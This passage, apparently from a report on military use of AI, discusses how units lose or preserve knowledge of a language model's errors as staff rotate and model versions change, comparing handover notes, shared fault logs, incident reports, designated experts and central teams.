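Individuals and teams did not differ significantly in how many points they lost. But teams had gained more from training, so they kept about 75% of their gain, compared with 60% for individuals. By their third mission, both did better than at the end of training, and they did not differ significantly in how fast they relearned.

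The order of practice mattered more. Teams that restarted together lost 93 points, while teams whose members first completed a ten-minute mission alone lost only 35. Doing a team mission first did not help people's later solo scores nearly as much, probably because each person practiced only one role. The teams whose members started alone may have done better partly because they had ten more minutes of practice before their team score counted.

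A returning staff could easily do the same by having each officer check a few summaries alone, including some from other cells, before the first collective exercise. But the students kept the same teammates, so the experiment can't show how much a team loses when someone new replaces one of its members.

### Why units lose knowledge of a model's faults

Shipyard workers can see a failed weld, and a mechanic can keep a broken part. But when a language model leaves a condition out of a summary, the captain who notices can fix it in a minute, and the corrected version shows no trace of the error. That solves his own problem, so he has little reason to record it.

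He also can't tell from one omission whether he has found a pattern. In the earlier example, an officer needed 12 working weeks to see enough annex answers to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 6%. If the developer releases a new version every three months, the officer learns the pattern just as that version is replaced. Six officers who pool their checks could see the same number of answers in two weeks.

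Pooling works only if the records include checks that found no errors, because a list of three errors doesn't show whether they came from 15 answers or 500.

### Where to keep the knowledge

A unit has several ways to preserve what its members learn, but none has been tested for knowledge of an AI model's faults. The last column of the table lists the closest evidence for each.

| Carrier | Main weakness | Nearest evidence |
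|---|---|---|
| Handover note | The writer may forget a fault, or describe a version no longer in use | David and Brachet's argument that records limit losses from turnover |
| Shared fault log | Busy users may not fill it in | The same argument, and Army field tests that support good written job aids |
| Incident reports | They miss faults that somebody corrects in time | None in this research |
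| Designated expert | The expert leaves too | O'Mara's link between squad leaders' time in a company and performance |
| Central team | Its findings may not reach users | None in this research |

A handover note takes little effort, but an officer who writes one at the end of a two-year tour has to describe up to eight versions of a tool that is updated every quarter. She will remember the current version best, and that is the one her successor needs most. If the successor arrives after she has left, nobody can explain a vague entry.

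Incident reports leave out more. The captain caught the error in the spring before it did any harm, so his discovery would not have produced a report. The unit's first report would have come when the column stopped at the river.

A designated expert can answer questions that no form covers, and newcomers know whom to ask. If departures are random, a unit with one expert has a one-in-three chance of losing that person in any year, but a unit with two has only a one-in-nine chance of losing both. Choosing two people whose tours end at different times lowers the risk further, because one can always teach the other's replacement.

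Central teams can see faults that are too rare for one headquarters to notice. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force already places technical experts in operational units (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Its mission is to speed up the use of generative AI, but its experts would also be well placed to collect fault reports from one unit and warn others.

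Recording faults centrally is not enough. Tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications before the 2003 shootdowns, but the crews' training never covered them.

The shared log looks like the best place to start, with a named person to maintain it and a short summary card for users. Each entry should give the model version, the instruction, the source documents, the error, and how many similar outputs the officer checked. An entry containing part of an operational plan needs the same protection as the plan, which will limit how widely a unit can share it. The person maintaining the log could instead give other units an invented plan that triggers the same error.

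### When turnover helps

People who leave also take false beliefs with them. Writing about technology in general, David and Brachet similarly argue that a company loses less when experienced workers leave if a new technology has made their experience obsolete.

This matters a great deal for language models, because their faults may change faster than the staff does. The next table uses the assumptions from an earlier example, in which a new version arrives every three months, so a lesson has to survive four updates a year, each with a one-in-four chance of changing the error profile enough to matter.

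| Time since the fault appeared | Witnesses still in the unit | Chance that the lesson is still accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 32% |
| 2 years | 44% | 10% |
| 3 years | 30% | 3% |

On these assumptions, most of what officers know about their tools when they leave after three years is already out of date. A unit should therefore care more about telling everyone about a new fault this week than about recording it for a successor in three years. A unit that keeps one model version throughout a deployment is an exception, since its lessons apply for as long as it uses that version. Checking habits also stay useful after an update, so a unit still loses something when a careful officer leaves.

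A unit clearly gains from replacing a veteran if the newcomer has trained on the current version. In the 100-question example, a veteran using the old rule catches three of the new version's eight errors, while a newcomer with an up-to-date card could catch all eight.

Replacing a veteran with an untrained newcomer usually makes things worse, because even the veteran's stale cue catches more errors than random checks would. The newcomer may do better if the veteran has become so cautious that he rejects every annex answer unread. The veteran then discards 12 right answers and accepts five wrong ones, while a newcomer who accepts everything accepts all eight wrong ones. Replacing the veteran helps only if accepting a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as discarding a right one. That may be true for leave schedules but probably not for river crossings.

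A false belief can remain in a unit after the person who held it leaves. If the veteran taught his colleagues to distrust annexes, or wrote that rule into an undated handover note, the unit may keep following the rule after everyone who saw the original fault has gone.

The unit can correct outdated beliefs about a tool without waiting for people to leave. Because each log entry includes the source documents and the error, the keeper can rerun it on each new version, several times to allow for chance. If the fault no longer appears, the keeper takes it off the card but saves the case to test on the next update, because the fault could return.
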